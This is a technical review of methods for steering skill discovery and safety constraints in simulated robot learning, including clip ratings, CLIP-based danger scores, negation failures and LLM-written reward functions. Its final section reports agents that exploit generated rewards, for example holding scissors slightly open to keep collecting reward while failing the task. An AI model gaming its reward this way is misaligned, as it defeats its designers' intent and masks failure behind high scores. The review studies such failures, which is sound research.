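The threshold β balances compliance against diversity. In one test, a program standing in for the person preferred a half-cheetah to run backwards. The skills covered little ground when β was low and were too similar when it was high. Setting β to 0.5 gave the widest range of speeds.

The comparisons also helped determine how the skills differed. CDP learned nothing relevant when it used the cheetah's full state. When it instead used features from the reward network's last hidden layer, it learned to run backwards at various speeds, about as well as when the researchers specified speed as what should vary.

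The researchers' later method, *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery*, multiplies the learned preference reward by a weight. A negative weight led to skills contrary to human values, so they recommend keeping it positive.

### COLLIE: spreading a few labels over a map

*COLLIE* uses ratings of single clips instead of comparisons. A person marks a clip of 20 successive states as bad (0), neutral (1) or good (2), and every state in the clip gets that label. COLLIE then estimates how desirable other states are from their positions on METRA's latent map φ, without training a separate classifier.

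For a state s, let d_k be the distance on the map to the nearest state with label k. The weight is

p_k = exp(−d_k) / (exp(−d_0) + exp(−d_1) + exp(−d_2))

w(s) = p_1 + 2p_2

and the agent's reward is

r = w(s)(φ(s') − φ(s))ᵀz

If the nearest bad, neutral and good states are 3, 1 and 2 units away, the weight is about 1.15, so the agent receives slightly more reward than with METRA. If the agent's state coincides with a bad one and the nearest neutral and good states are 4 units away, the weight is about 0.05. Most of the tests used only bad and neutral labels, which keep the weight between 0 and 1. Because the weight multiplies METRA's reward, COLLIE has the same loophole as DoDont and FoG.

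The method assumes that neighbouring states on the map are equally desirable. Formally, if g(s) is the label a person would give, then for every ε > 0 there has to be a δ > 0 such that

‖φ(s₁) − φ(s₂)‖ ≤ δ implies P[g(s₁) = g(s₂)] ≥ 1 − ε

The argument for this is that the same label usually fits successive states, and METRA's constraint keeps those states close together on its map. But the constraint sets only a maximum distance and doesn't force different states apart, so an upright ant and an overturned one could share a point on the map. A label for one would then also apply to the other.

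The assumption also fails at the edge of a hazard, where a single step can take the agent from a safe state to an unsafe one. With only bad and neutral labels, the weight becomes

w(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(d_1 − d_0))

The weight falls to 0.05 only when the nearest neutral state is about 3 units further away than the nearest bad one. In the middle of a hazard 2 units wide, with a bad label at that point and neutral labels at both edges, the weight is still 0.27, so an agent crossing a narrow hazard keeps about a quarter of its reward. The labelling rule partly compensates by marking a whole clip as bad if any of its states is bad, which spreads the bad label to safe ground nearby.

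### The error bound

*COLLIE* includes a proof about how often the labels inferred from the map are wrong. If the program picks the label with the highest p_k, it always picks the label of the nearest labelled state. The proof adapts a 1967 result on such nearest-neighbour methods to three labels:

error rate ≤ 2P* − (3/2)(P*)²

P* is the Bayes error rate, the lowest error rate any method could achieve with the same information. COLLIE's inferred label is wrong at most 9.6% of the time if P* is 5%, and at most 34% of the time if P* is 20%.

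The bound holds only as the number of labels of each kind grows without limit, and it assumes that the labelled states are independent random samples. In most tasks, COLLIE used 40 clips of 20 consecutive states each, or 800 states in total. It also chose clips that differed from those already labelled. In a task with four holes in the floor, this scored almost twice as high as choosing clips at random. But because the states were consecutive and the clips were not chosen at random, the samples were not independent, so the bound doesn't apply to the experiments.

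Even with unlimited labels, the bound would apply only to the inferred label, not the weight. A state can be correctly classified as bad and still have a weight of 0.45 because a neutral state is almost as close. The bound also limits only the average error over all states, so the errors could all be at the edge of a hazard. If the map puts upright and overturned robots at the same point, no method that relies on the map can tell them apart, and P* itself is high.

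### How close COLLIE came to a perfect labeller

The researchers tested COLLIE on ten tasks with five simulated bodies, running each method five times. A program with access to each task's rules supplied 40 labels for tasks with state variables and 100 for tasks with camera images. The baselines were DIAYN, LSD, METRA and versions of two guided methods, DoDont and DDG, that collected their examples during training. An "oracle" version of COLLIE used a hand-written weight.

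The main score is the number of safe squares of floor the agent visited minus the number of unsafe ones (for the cheetah, sections of a line):

| Task | METRA | DoDont (adapted) | COLLIE | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, stay in a northern wedge | −1,426 | 1,307 | 1,333 | 1,381 |
| Ant, stay inside a circle | −1,247 | −428 | 362 | 621 |
| Ant, avoid four holes | 1,179 | 1,132 | 1,149 | 1,296 |
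| Cheetah, stay on the right | −8 | 83 | 102 | 98 |
| Quadruped, northern wedge (images) | −201 | 115 | 128 | 113 |
| Humanoid, avoid four holes (images) | 22 | 76 | 81 | 75 |

COLLIE came close to the oracle on most tasks, and where it scored higher, the difference was within the variation between runs. On the circle, it reached only 58% of the oracle's score, and 81% of the squares it visited were safe, compared with 94% for the oracle.

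In the task with four holes, METRA scored slightly higher than COLLIE because its ant covered much more ground, although the ant had no reason to avoid the holes. About 75% of the squares it entered were safe, compared with 91% for COLLIE. Together with the scores, these percentages imply that METRA's ant entered roughly 600 unsafe squares and COLLIE's roughly 130. For a designer who wants the ant to avoid holes, how often it enters unsafe squares matters more than the score.

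The learned skills were also useful to a controller that used them to steer the cheetah to goals without flipping. It scored 45 with COLLIE's skills, 47 with the oracle's and 22 with METRA's.

With 10 labels instead of 40, the average score in the northern wedge fell from 1,333 to 801, and results varied widely between runs. Random labels in a narrow band around the border lowered the wedge score to 1,084 but made no difference in the circle. Real people supplied 40 labels for each of five runs of the circle task, and the average score was almost the same, at 361. They could see the rule while rating drawings of the ant's path, which is easier than judging a robot's posture from a video.

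Neither COLLIE nor the oracle explored the ground directly behind the holes. Better labels would not change this, because METRA rewards progress in direction z. An ant that has gone around a hole continues parallel to z and has no reason to turn into the area behind it.

### Naming kinds of behaviour

Good, neutral and bad are enough to rule things out, but a designer may want an agent to learn several specific kinds of behaviour. In Semantically Relevant Skill Discovery (SRSD), Hussonnois and colleagues have a person sort clips into categories, as in their definition of semantic diversity, and train a network to predict the labels. Part of the skill vector z names a category, and the rest is random. The agent receives

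r_rel = log p(c_z | s, a)

where c_z is the category named in z and p is the predicted probability that the agent's current behaviour belongs to it. Two other rewards encourage the agent to explore and to make its skills distinguishable. The weight on r_rel increases as labels come in.

The researchers argue that categories use a person's time better than comparisons when there are many kinds of behaviour. Let p be the share of irrelevant clips, and suppose the rest are evenly divided among n categories. A category label is informative with probability 1 − p. If the program wants to learn about one particular category, a comparison helps only if its first clip belongs to that category and its second does not:

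q(1 − q), with q = (1 − p)/n

When half the clips are irrelevant, a label is informative 50% of the time, while a comparison is informative 11% of the time with four categories and 3% with sixteen. Accepting the two clips in either order would double the comparison figures, but they would still fall as the number of categories grows. In a simulated room divided into target sectors, the skills learned from comparisons covered the sectors noticeably worse when there were four or more, while SRSD still covered them fairly evenly.

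With 1,400 simulated labels, SRSD usually beat earlier methods on 12 locomotion tasks after brief further training. Without that training, its lead over *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* was not statistically clear. The comparison with the unguided methods favoured SRSD, because the categories were the test tasks and the simulated labeller used those tasks' rewards.

The designer has to supply the labels and choose the number of categories. A person can label a behaviour only after the agent has shown it, which can take a while. When the program chose clips at random, only 2% of those from a one-legged hopper were relevant. Choosing clips by their predicted category raised the share of relevant clips above 50% for every body tested.

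The researchers also labeled paths in the simulated room themselves, giving 400 labels in about 20 minutes. Their labels disagreed with the simulated ones 30% of the time, partly because they accepted paths that ended just outside a target, but the resulting skills looked similar to those learned from simulated labels. In simulation, the skills suffered limited damage when 10% of the labels were wrong, but were much worse before further training when more than 50% were wrong.

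### Starting from recorded movement

A complex humanoid may produce good behaviour too rarely for anyone to label it. DIAYN and METRA mostly made its joints move at random. *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (RGSD), by Rho and colleagues, instead uses 20 motion-capture clips of walking, running, sidestepping, moving backwards and punching, each two to five seconds long.

Before the agent moves at all, a network μ learns to map each frame to a direction in a 16-dimensional space. For two frames a and b from one clip, and frames n_j from other clips, it minimises

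−log [exp(κ μ(a)ᵀμ(b)) / (exp(κ μ(a)ᵀμ(b)) + Σ exp(κ μ(a)ᵀμ(n_j)))]

with a constant κ. The loss is small when frames from one clip share a direction and different clips point in different directions. The agent then trains with DIAYN's reward, which here becomes a constant plus κ μ(s)ᵀz. In 70% of the episodes, z is the direction of a clip, so the agent earns most by imitating it. In the rest z is random, and the agent develops new movements between the recorded ones.

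RGSD uses DIAYN because METRA's reward doesn't suit repeated movements. A walking cycle ends in the pose it started from, so METRA's total reward for it is zero if the state describes only the body. Adding the robot's position to the state would fix this, but the skills would then differ mainly in direction of travel.

The sidestepping clips contain no turns, but the agent learned to sidestep while turning by various amounts. A user can also change z to trade compliance for diversity without retraining. Values close to a clip's direction produce near copies, and values further away produce looser variations.

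Rho and colleagues then trained controllers to reach goals while sidestepping or moving backwards. RGSD's humanoid kept to the required style, even taking a wide detour so that it could move backwards to a goal that was in front of it. A humanoid trained with Meta Motivo's method on the same 20 clips moved backwards only if the goal was behind it. With another method, CALM, the humanoid ran forwards regardless of the required style. The comparison doesn't show how Meta Motivo would have done with its usual 29 hours of recordings. When the task was to reproduce the clips, Meta Motivo's movements usually looked more natural, while RGSD's followed the exact positions more closely.

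The designer has to find suitable recordings and fit them to the robot's body. RGSD produces variations on these recordings but does not yet combine them into, for example, punching while walking.

### Letting a game decide which skills matter

Rho and colleagues' 2026 method, Game-Guided Skill Discovery (GGSD), needs no examples. Two simulated robots compete at sumo, fencing, air hockey or boxing, and the agent trains against saved copies of its earlier selves. A high-level policy sees both players and chooses one of five or six skills every ten steps. A low-level policy, which sees only its own body and the chosen skill, moves the joints. The rewards are

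r_high = r_game

r_low = r_game + λ log q(z|s)

The second term in r_low is DIAYN's reward for skills that the discriminator can tell apart. The game steers the agent toward behaviour that helps it win, and the DIAYN term encourages each skill to learn a different part of that behaviour.

The boxing humanoid learned to walk, guard and punch. After training, five participants, two of them authors of the paper, controlled the agents with a keyboard in place of the high-level policy. After at most five minutes of practice, they steered an ant through a maze, pushed a cube with it and steered the humanoid through another maze. They succeeded in at least 84% of attempts on each task, though the agents had trained only on sumo and boxing.

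Rho and colleagues describe game rules as lightweight guidance that takes only a few lines of code. That description fits sumo, which has five reward terms. But boxing has eleven, including rewards for facing and approaching the opponent and penalties for straining the joints, so a designer still has to write a fairly detailed reward.

The game also limits what the agent learns. The researchers point out that boxing is unlikely to teach a robot to handle objects delicately. Different training runs can produce different sets of skills, and a skill's effect can depend on what came before it. For instance, a skill can produce a much stronger punch than usual if the humanoid is leaning back. Players can use this for combinations, but a designer can't specify in advance what each key will do.

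### Cost, expression and errors

| Guidance | Main cost | What it can express | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety rule | Expert time to write a formula | Conditions on measured variables | A case the formula leaves out |
| Comparisons (CDP) | A person's time during training | One overall preference | Skills that are too alike |
| Clip ratings (COLLIE) | 40 to 100 labels | Anything a viewer can call good or bad | Wrong weights near edges |
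| Categories (SRSD) | Up to 1,400 labels | Several kinds of behaviour | No labels for rare behaviour |
| Recordings (RGSD) | Motion capture fitted to the body | Styles that are hard to define | Nothing far from the recordings |
| Game rules (GGSD) | A game, its rewards and long training | Whatever helps to win | Skills nobody asked for |
| Sentences (FoG) | Two sentences and many CLIP queries | Whatever CLIP recognises in an image | The same misjudgement every time |

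Some of these errors are easier to notice than others. Anyone can read a list of 20 recordings and see that it includes no jumping. A gap in a safety rule or a systematic mistake by CLIP may only show up in the trained agent's behaviour. People who label clips watch the agent as it learns, so they may notice a problem early.

The drawback of labels is that the agent must show unwanted behavior before anyone can label it. In COLLIE's ant and cheetah tests, the first label came after a fifth of the training. A rule or a sentence can apply from the first step, which matters for a real robot if a single fall is expensive.

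No published test of CDP, COLLIE, SRSD, RGSD or GGSD included LGSD or FoG. COLLIE and FoG both kept an ant in the north and discouraged a cheetah from flipping, but their results can't be compared directly because FoG counted half the floor as north, COLLIE counted a quarter, and they measured flipping differently. The closest thing to a direct comparison is FoG's uneven test against DoDont's videos. A fairer test would train the same cheetah with two sentences, 40 ratings or a coded rule, and report the flips, ground covered and hours of human work for each method.

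## Stating prohibitions in words, 2021–2026

FoG withholds reward for prohibited states. Constrained reinforcement learning keeps prohibitions separate from the reward, and researchers have tried to let people state those prohibitions in sentences. The agents in this work train on an ordinary task reward, so the results don't show which skills an agent would discover without one. The work is still relevant because some of these agents learn from the same signal as FoG, the similarity between a camera image and a sentence, and two studies from 2026 tested what that signal measures.

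### A cost, a budget and a multiplier

In constrained reinforcement learning, every step produces a cost c as well as a reward r. The cost might be 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. The designer also sets a budget d, and the agent has to

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where J_R and J_C are the average total reward and cost of an episode under the policy π. A common method, PPO-Lagrangian, in effect trains the policy on r − λc. The multiplier λ is the price of one unit of cost, and in its simplest form it changes after each round of training by the rule

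λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d))

with a small step size η. If the budget is 25, η is 0.01 and the average cost is 40, λ rises by 0.15. It goes on rising while the agent overspends and falls when the agent has budget to spare, much like the multiplier that keeps METRA's latent map within its limits.

Suppose an ant that earns 1 point of reward per step can reach a large open area by crossing a forbidden strip five steps wide. Under FoG's strictest setting, the ant loses five points by crossing the strip but may gain many times that in the open area. With a constraint, the penalty for crossing rises until the ant crosses rarely enough to stay within the budget. A fixed penalty would also discourage crossing, but the designer would have to guess its size. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2020) warn in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints* that a large penalty can destabilise training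 or teach the agent not to move.

The budget limits only the average cost per episode. If one episode in five has a cost of 120 and the others have none, the average is 24, which satisfies a budget of 25. Researchers therefore often count episodes with very high costs separately.

### Rules written by crowd workers

Yang, Hu and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2021, wanted people to be able to state a constraint without writing a cost function. They built HazardWorld, a set of simulated environments, and paid crowd workers to write the rules, 984 for a grid world and 2,381 for a simple robot. In the grid world, the agent collects a ball, a box and a key among tiles of lava, water and grass. The rules come in three kinds:

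- Budgetary rules limit how often the agent may do something, such as walking on lava at most five times.
- Relational rules set a minimum distance, such as staying more than two steps away from water.
- Sequential rules depend on earlier events, as in "Make sure you don't walk on water after walking on grass."

FoG's score can't express the first or third kind, because it rates each state without regard to what came before.

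Their agent, POLCO, has two parts. An interpreter reads the rule and the agent's view of the surrounding 7-by-7 tiles, marks the forbidden tiles and predicts how many violations the rule allows. For sequential rules, it also keeps a record of where the agent has been. A policy network then receives the marks, the predicted limit and a running count of violations. The researchers first trained the interpreter on the violations of an agent that moved at random, then trained the policy network.

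The researchers tested POLCO on new maps with new wordings, and changed the value of the key from 3 to −3. The simulator no longer reported violations, so the agent had to work out from the text what to avoid. POLCO earned up to 11 times as much reward as the comparison methods and had up to 1.8 times fewer violations. Removing the marks raised violations by two thirds. POLCO could also follow several rules at once after training on one at a time, because the program adds up their marks.

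Yang, Hu and colleagues say that the absolute scores still left a lot of room for improvement. The test used new wordings, but the underlying constraints were the same as in training. During training, the interpreter had learned from correct answers that the simulator supplied, so somebody had already written each rule as a formula.

### Predicting a violation from two sentences

Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models*, removed the need for these answers. GPT-3.5 first condenses a person's rule, which may be wordy or vague. A template describes what the agent is doing, and a small language model embeds both texts. The predicted cost is

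ĉ = 1 if cos(h_rule, h_event) > T, and 0 otherwise

where h_rule and h_event are the embeddings and T is a threshold, 0.4 in the grid world. ELLM runs the same check to reward an agent for reaching a goal. Here a match leads to a penalty, and the multiplier rises when the predicted costs exceed the budget.

The method needs a rule against stepping on lava and a report that the agent is on lava to have similar embeddings, although the rule forbids what the report describes. It therefore works best if the embedding captures the lava and mostly leaves out the prohibition.

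Lou and colleagues fine-tuned the embedding model on pairs of rules so that two rules against the same thing would get similar embeddings. It then caught 98.0% of violations, up from 86.6% without fine-tuning. About one alarm in ten was false, and the F1 score, which combines both kinds of error, was 93.7%. Condensing the rules also reduced the agent's violations, from 6.8 to 3.2 per episode on a map filled with lava except for one winding path.

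Asking GPT-3.5 directly whether the agent had broken the rule gave the worst results. GPT-4 did better, but not as well as the embedding comparison. This ranking may not hold for today's models. In some tasks, Lou and colleagues' agent broke fewer rules than agents trained on the true costs, possibly because false alarms kept it away from risky but permitted places.

These tests used only 20 rules per environment, and each rule covered one type of hazard. The templates also used the simulator's data, so the program never had to recognise lava in a picture.

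### CLIP as a warning signal

In driving simulators, the cost usually appears only when the car hits something. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision-Language Signals in Constrained RL*, tested whether CLIP could provide an earlier signal. Their program compares a camera image with several captions of safe driving and several of dangerous driving, such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier". Let u₊ and u₋ be the average similarities to the two groups and m = u₊ − u₋ the margin between them. The program turns the margin into a confidence

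κ = |2σ(100m) − 1|, with σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x))

and adds a bonus to the reward:

r + 0.1 · κ · (u₊ + 1)/2

The average danger score also enters the rule for the multiplier, which now rises or falls with

(J_C − d) + η₂(c̄ − τ)

where c̄ is the average of (u₋ + 1)/2 over a round of training, τ is a reference level and η₂ is a small weight. The true collision costs stay as they were.

The formula for κ discards the sign of the margin. A margin of 0.02 gives a confidence of 0.76 whether it favours the safe captions or the dangerous ones. The bonus therefore hardly distinguishes a frame that looks clearly safe from one that looks clearly dangerous.

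With a budget of 25, Tetteh and Fleming counted an episode as catastrophic if its cost exceeded 100:

| Simulated task | Training runs per method | Without CLIP | With CLIP | 95% interval for the change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive Easy | 3 | 14.0% | 32.7% | +5.3 to +35.3 |
| MetaDrive Medium | 5 | 26.0% | 28.0% | −8.8 to +14.0 |
| MetaDrive Hard | 10 | 31.6% | 19.4% | −21.8 to −3.2 |
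| Bullet Car-Reach | 6 | 13.2% | 12.7% | −3.1 to +1.9 |

The Hard setting has the densest traffic and the largest map. The improvement there is probably real, but its size is uncertain because the catastrophe rate differed by 8.2 points when the researchers trained a second set of agents the same way. Some of the improvement may come from cars that did very little. With CLIP, 28.6% of episodes had no cost and almost no reward, compared with 5.2% without it. The increase in the Easy setting is larger but is based on only three runs, and the researchers did not find its cause.

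The change to the multiplier can't explain either result. In FormulaOne, a simulated racing task, the CLIP term tightened the budget of 25 by about 0.001. Recalculating 8,572 recorded updates without the term changed λ by less than 0.0004 in every run. A larger weight would not have made the term warn of approaching collisions, because c̄ is an average over thousands of steps and would discard the timing of even a perfect detector's signal.

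Tetteh and Fleming also tested whether individual scores gave warning of a collision, again in FormulaOne. They calculated how often a moment shortly before a collision scored higher than another collision-free moment, for windows of 1 to 40 steps. A useless score would be higher half the time. All 96 figures, including those for the danger score, were between 0.149 and 0.497, so CLIP's danger score tended to be lower before a crash than at other times. Tetteh and Fleming did not repeat this test in MetaDrive, where the catastrophe rate had fallen.

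### Drives by policies that never saw the score

A score that reliably falls before a collision could still be inverted and used as a warning, but only if the hazard causes the fall. The pair's next study, *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026), investigated why the score falls.

They recorded 180 FormulaOne episodes by three policies that had trained without CLIP and never received its score, so the score couldn't influence the driving. They then used CLIP to score the view from the driver's seat against four safe and four dangerous captions. The recordings contained 130 collisions that followed at least 20 steps without contact. From about 20 steps before the collision, CLIP's confidence κ was 0.160 lower than at other moments in the same episode, and it stayed at that level as the car got closer.

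Cars crash more often near a barrier, so the score might only reflect distance to the barrier. To test this, the researchers matched each moment before a collision with collision-free moments that had similar hazard geometry. They matched the moments in five ways, using combinations of the distance and direction of the nearest hazard, the distance to anything in front of the car and the time until contact. The drop remained between 0.131 and 0.153, so the score contains some information about coming collisions that these measures do not.

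If CLIP were detecting the barrier, the drop should be largest when a barrier is close. The drop was 0.34 standard deviations when the nearest hazard was close, which is compatible with no drop, and 1.37 when it was far away. Tetteh and Fleming didn't formally test the difference between the two. They attribute the result to the captions, all eight of which describe a racing car on a track. When the car starts to point the wrong way, its view looks less like that scene, and this can happen well before a barrier comes into sight.

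### Captions about cheese and fruit bowls

To test this explanation, they rewrote the safe captions and scored the same frames again. The changes below are in standard deviations, and "unclear" marks those whose interval includes zero:

| Captions | Example | Change before a collision | Correlation with the original safe captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Centred on the track, driving safely | −0.53 | 1.00 |
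| Dangerous | About to crash into the barrier | −0.23 (unclear) | 0.90 |
| Safe, negated | Not centred, not driving safely | −0.51 | 0.95 |
| Absurd | The racecar is made of cheese | −0.36 (unclear) | 0.74 |
| Off topic | A bowl of fruit on a table | +0.44 | −0.26 |

The result was almost the same whether the captions described the car as driving safely or as not driving safely, so their topic evidently mattered far more than what they stated about it.

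The researchers also replaced the contrast between safe and dangerous captions with the average similarity to all eight. Before the same collisions, this average fell 73% as much as the original score, even though it does not distinguish safe from dangerous. The 73% is not a share of the original margin, because subtracting one group of captions from the other removes whatever they have in common.

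The division into safe and dangerous captions mattered somewhat. Of the 70 ways to split the eight captions into two groups of four, it had the third-strongest effect, but the two stronger splits mixed safe and dangerous captions. Two measures that use no language also changed before collisions. The variation in pixel brightness changed roughly half as much as the margin, and the density of edges in the image changed roughly two thirds as much. With only three policies, the study couldn't establish whether CLIP was better than these measures.

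The camera position also made a large difference. Tetteh and Fleming rendered the same moments from four positions, this time with ten policies. The drop was 0.45 standard deviations from the driver's seat, but from behind the car or above it, the drop was at most 0.14 and no longer distinguishable from zero. In PointGoal1, another task in the same simulator, only the overhead views showed a drop, while in a third task, CarButton1, three of the four views did. The hazards in PointGoal1 are flat discs that are hard to see from the side, so the researchers made them taller, but this did not shift the advantage to the first-person view. The researchers have no rule for predicting which camera will work.

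### Replacing the confidence with a constant

None of this rules out that the score helps an agent to learn. Tetteh and Fleming therefore trained new agents in MetaDrive's Hard setting. For some they fixed the confidence at 0.85, its average, and for others they replayed the confidence values from an unrelated episode:

| Confidence during training | Training runs | Catastrophic episodes |
|---|---|---|
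| No CLIP bonus | 10 | 28.1% |
| From the current image | 10 | 19.2% |
| Constant | 15 | 17.6% |
| From another episode | 15 | 21.0% |

The constant did at least as well as the real CLIP signal. Its advantage over training without CLIP would arise by chance in about 4% of such experiments, while the difference between the constant and the real signal could easily have arisen by chance. The experiment was too small to show that the two are equally good, but it shows that fewer catastrophes do not prove that CLIP detected the hazards.

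The test replaces only the confidence. In the first study's formula, the bonus also includes the similarity to the safe captions, which would still come from the current image but varies little. With a typical CLIP similarity of about 0.25, the bonus is roughly 0.05 at every step, whatever the camera shows. If crashes end episodes early, a steady bonus might encourage a car to stay in the episode longer, though neither study tested this.

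### What this means for FoG's two sentences

FoG also in effect subtracts one similarity from another, since it checks which of two sentences fits an image better. That rule would be almost useless with the eight racing captions, because the margin favoured the safe captions in 99% of the first-person frames. Nearly every step would earn the full reward, so the agent would train on something close to METRA's reward.

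FoG's results are more encouraging. Its cheetah flipped less than the one trained with METRA, which in effect uses a constant score, and random errors in the score led to more flips. The link between the score and the current image therefore mattered in FoG, whereas Tetteh and Fleming found no sign that it mattered in driving. The tasks differ in that a single frame can show that a robot is upside down, while an approaching collision depends on what will happen next.

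But the cheetah could have stopped flipping because CLIP responded to something that accompanies a flip, such as how much floor is in view. Such a cue might fail with another camera or floor. Nobody has reported training FoG with negated or absurd sentences. If a cheetah also stopped flipping when the unwanted sentence described a robot made of cheese, the meaning of the designer's sentence would have had little effect on the behavior.

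### CLIP and the word "not"

The simplest way to write a prohibition is with the word "not", which CLIP handles badly. In *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) had CLIP and similar models pick the correct description of a picture from four. Most scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, and the best result was 39%. On one set of photographs, CLIP was right 82% of the time when the correct description listed what was in the picture, and 3% of the time when it listed only what was missing. Larger versions of CLIP did no better.

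*Negation Through Affirmation* (Pokhrel, Anvekar and Sheshappanavar, 2026) reports the same pattern for another set of photographs, with scores of 69.1% and 6.8%. Scores this far below chance mean that CLIP favours wrong answers. In one example, the picture showed a tennis racket, and CLIP chose a sentence saying there was no tennis racket over the correct sentence, which said there was no car. CLIP tends to prefer a sentence that mentions something in the picture, even if the sentence says it is absent. If a designer used the phrase "does not flip over" to describe the wanted robot to FoG, CLIP could favour images of flipped robots, and the agent would get more reward for flipping.

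Negation appears in at most 0.7% of the captions CLIP learned from, according to *Not Just What's There* (2026), but CLIP still encodes it. In *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on the inner layers of CLIP's text network, and it distinguished captions from their negations with at least 99% accuracy. CLIP's final similarity score makes little use of this information. When they pushed the inner layers in the direction of negation, without retraining CLIP, the share of searches whose first result fitted the whole query rose from 44.9% to 54.3%. Retraining can make results worse, as it did for one model fine-tuned for negation, which returned pictures unrelated to the query.

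Another repair is to leave the "not" to the program. Pokhrel and colleagues turn "no chair" into a search for a chair and reflect the result:

score for "no chair" = 2c − e

where e is the evidence for a chair and c is a reference level between typical values with and without one. Together with similar rules for mixed sentences, this raised the accuracy of one version of CLIP from 24.8% to 82.4%. The best results relied on comparing the answer options with each other, which a program that scores single camera frames can't do in the same way. The method also looks for objects. It can't settle whether a skier is not looking at the camera, and many prohibitions for robots concern postures and events of this kind.

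Both of FoG's published sentences are affirmative, so they avoid the problem. Their embeddings may still be too close together, as those of the racing captions were. In ViT-B/32, the version of CLIP that Tetteh and Fleming used for most tests, the average similarity between a safe caption and a dangerous one was 0.883, the same as between two safe captions.

### Better-separated captions and newer models

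Changing the captions or the model did make the danger score rise before collisions:

| Model | Captions | Safe score | Danger score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | Original eight | −0.53 | −0.23 (unclear) |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | Two short labels | −0.18 (unclear) | +0.39 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Original eight | +0.14 (unclear) | +0.84 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Original eight | −0.59 | +0.29 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Two short labels | −0.41 | +0.23 (unclear) |

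The two labels were "safe driving conditions" and "driving danger or imminent collision". ViT-L/14 is a larger version of CLIP that places the two groups of captions further apart. Qwen2-VL-7B generates text, and its score for each caption is the probability it gives to "yes" when asked whether the image shows what the caption describes. The rise with ViT-L/14 was the most robust and might reflect real recognition of hazards, but Tetteh and Fleming can't tell, because they tested the negated, absurd and off-topic captions only with ViT-B/32.

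Some of Qwen2-VL's successors also have trouble with "not". Cai, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Skeleton-and-Strategy Prompting*, asked image-text models two-choice questions such as which animal is not standing. Three models with about eight billion parameters were right 65.1% to 73.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A short strategy for the type of question, which the models wrote themselves after seeing examples, raised this to 75.5% to 79.1%. A fixed instruction to answer the positive question and then pick the other option was less dependable, and lowered the accuracy of a smaller model, Qwen3VL-2B, from 51.0% to 29.8%.

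A program can avoid this by asking whether the robot is upside down and reversing the answer itself. Sammani and colleagues had newer Qwen models judge search results this way, asking whether the forbidden object was in the picture. None of these studies used such answers to train a skill-discovery agent.

Robots that take instructions directly have the same weakness. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested π0.5, a model that turns camera images and sentences into robot movements, in *Tell Robot What Not to Do*. In simulation it carried out 92.8% of ordinary instructions but only 2.6% of those with an exclusion, such as putting any food except the chips on a plate. When a small language model, Qwen3-VL-2B, first rewrote each exclusion as a positive command, success on instructions with exclusions rose to 55.7%, but success on ordinary instructions fell to 71.6% because the rewriting introduced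 errors.

Targeted training worked much better. Li, Sun and colleagues paired each exclusion with the command it ruled out and with positive commands that satisfied it, then trained a few added layers to handle the exclusion like a permitted command. The success rate reached 88.5% in simulation, with almost no loss on ordinary instructions, and rose from 12.4% to 88.8% on a real robot arm. The method needed no new recordings of robot movements, but the exclusions must be listed in advance, and the robot must already have the skills to do what remains allowed.

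## Turning a sentence into reward code, 2023–2026

Negation is easy to express in computer code, where one added symbol reverses a test. A designer who can't write the test can describe it to a language model, which then writes the program. Yang and colleagues obtained FoG's scores for numerical states this way, and the thresholds in LGSD's prompts serve a similar purpose. Such code runs fast and anyone can inspect it, but it may not match what the designer meant. Most of the evidence on how often it matches comes from agents trained for a set task.

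### Writing, training and revising

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, had GPT-4 write reward functions for simulated robots and improve them by trial and error. One search runs as follows:

1. GPT-4 receives a sentence describing the task and the source code that defines the state variables. It writes 16 reward functions, each a combination of named parts, such as a reward for turning an object towards a target angle and a penalty for spinning it too fast.
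2. A new agent trains on each function.
3. A task score F, which comes with the benchmark, rates the trained agents.
4. The program returns the best function to GPT-4, together with F and the value of each part at several points in training. GPT-4 writes 16 revised versions.

The search stops after five rounds and keeps the function with the highest F. Eureka's functions beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 tasks. The first attempts were often poor, and generating 32 functions at once worked less well than generating 16 in each of two rounds. When GPT-4 received only F and not the values of the reward function's separate parts, the average score on one group of tasks fell by 28.6%.

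When GPT-4 started from a reward function written by a person, the result outperformed both that function and the one Eureka generated without it. Ma and colleagues suggest that people usually know which variables matter but are less good at combining them into a reward. For a score function in skill discovery, the main task is picking the variable and a threshold, so a language model may help less there.

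The translation step is the same for a skill-discovery agent, but there is no F to tell good reward functions from bad ones. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that F may not exist for open-ended tasks and may not capture what people want. In one test, a person described in words what was wrong with how a humanoid ran, and GPT-4 revised the reward in response. The new agent ran a little slower than the one with the best score, but a large majority of 20 people preferred it.

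### Rewards that teach nothing and rewards that agents exploit

In *Causal Reward World Models*, Yang, Tong and colleagues (2026) counted two kinds of failure among reward functions generated for 20 tasks with simulated robot hands. Of Eureka's functions, 21.2% gave no useful signal, so both reward and success stayed near zero throughout training. Agents exploited another 10.4%, collecting high rewards while failing the task. The figures for URDP, a later method, were 12.6% and 4.7%.

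One task was to lift a pot with two hands. The language model added a reward for the pot's lifting speed, but that speed fluctuates rapidly while the hands are touching the pot, so the signal was too noisy for the agent to learn from. In another task, the hands had to open a pair of scissors. The model added a reward for having them open, and the agent kept collecting it by holding the scissors slightly open.

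The researchers were comparing rivals with their own method, though some of the researchers had also worked on URDP. They give no matching percentages for their own method. The percentages describe generated functions rather than finished agents, and Eureka uses F to discard the bad functions. Without F, a designer who picked one of Eureka's functions at random would have almost a one in three chance of getting a bad one.

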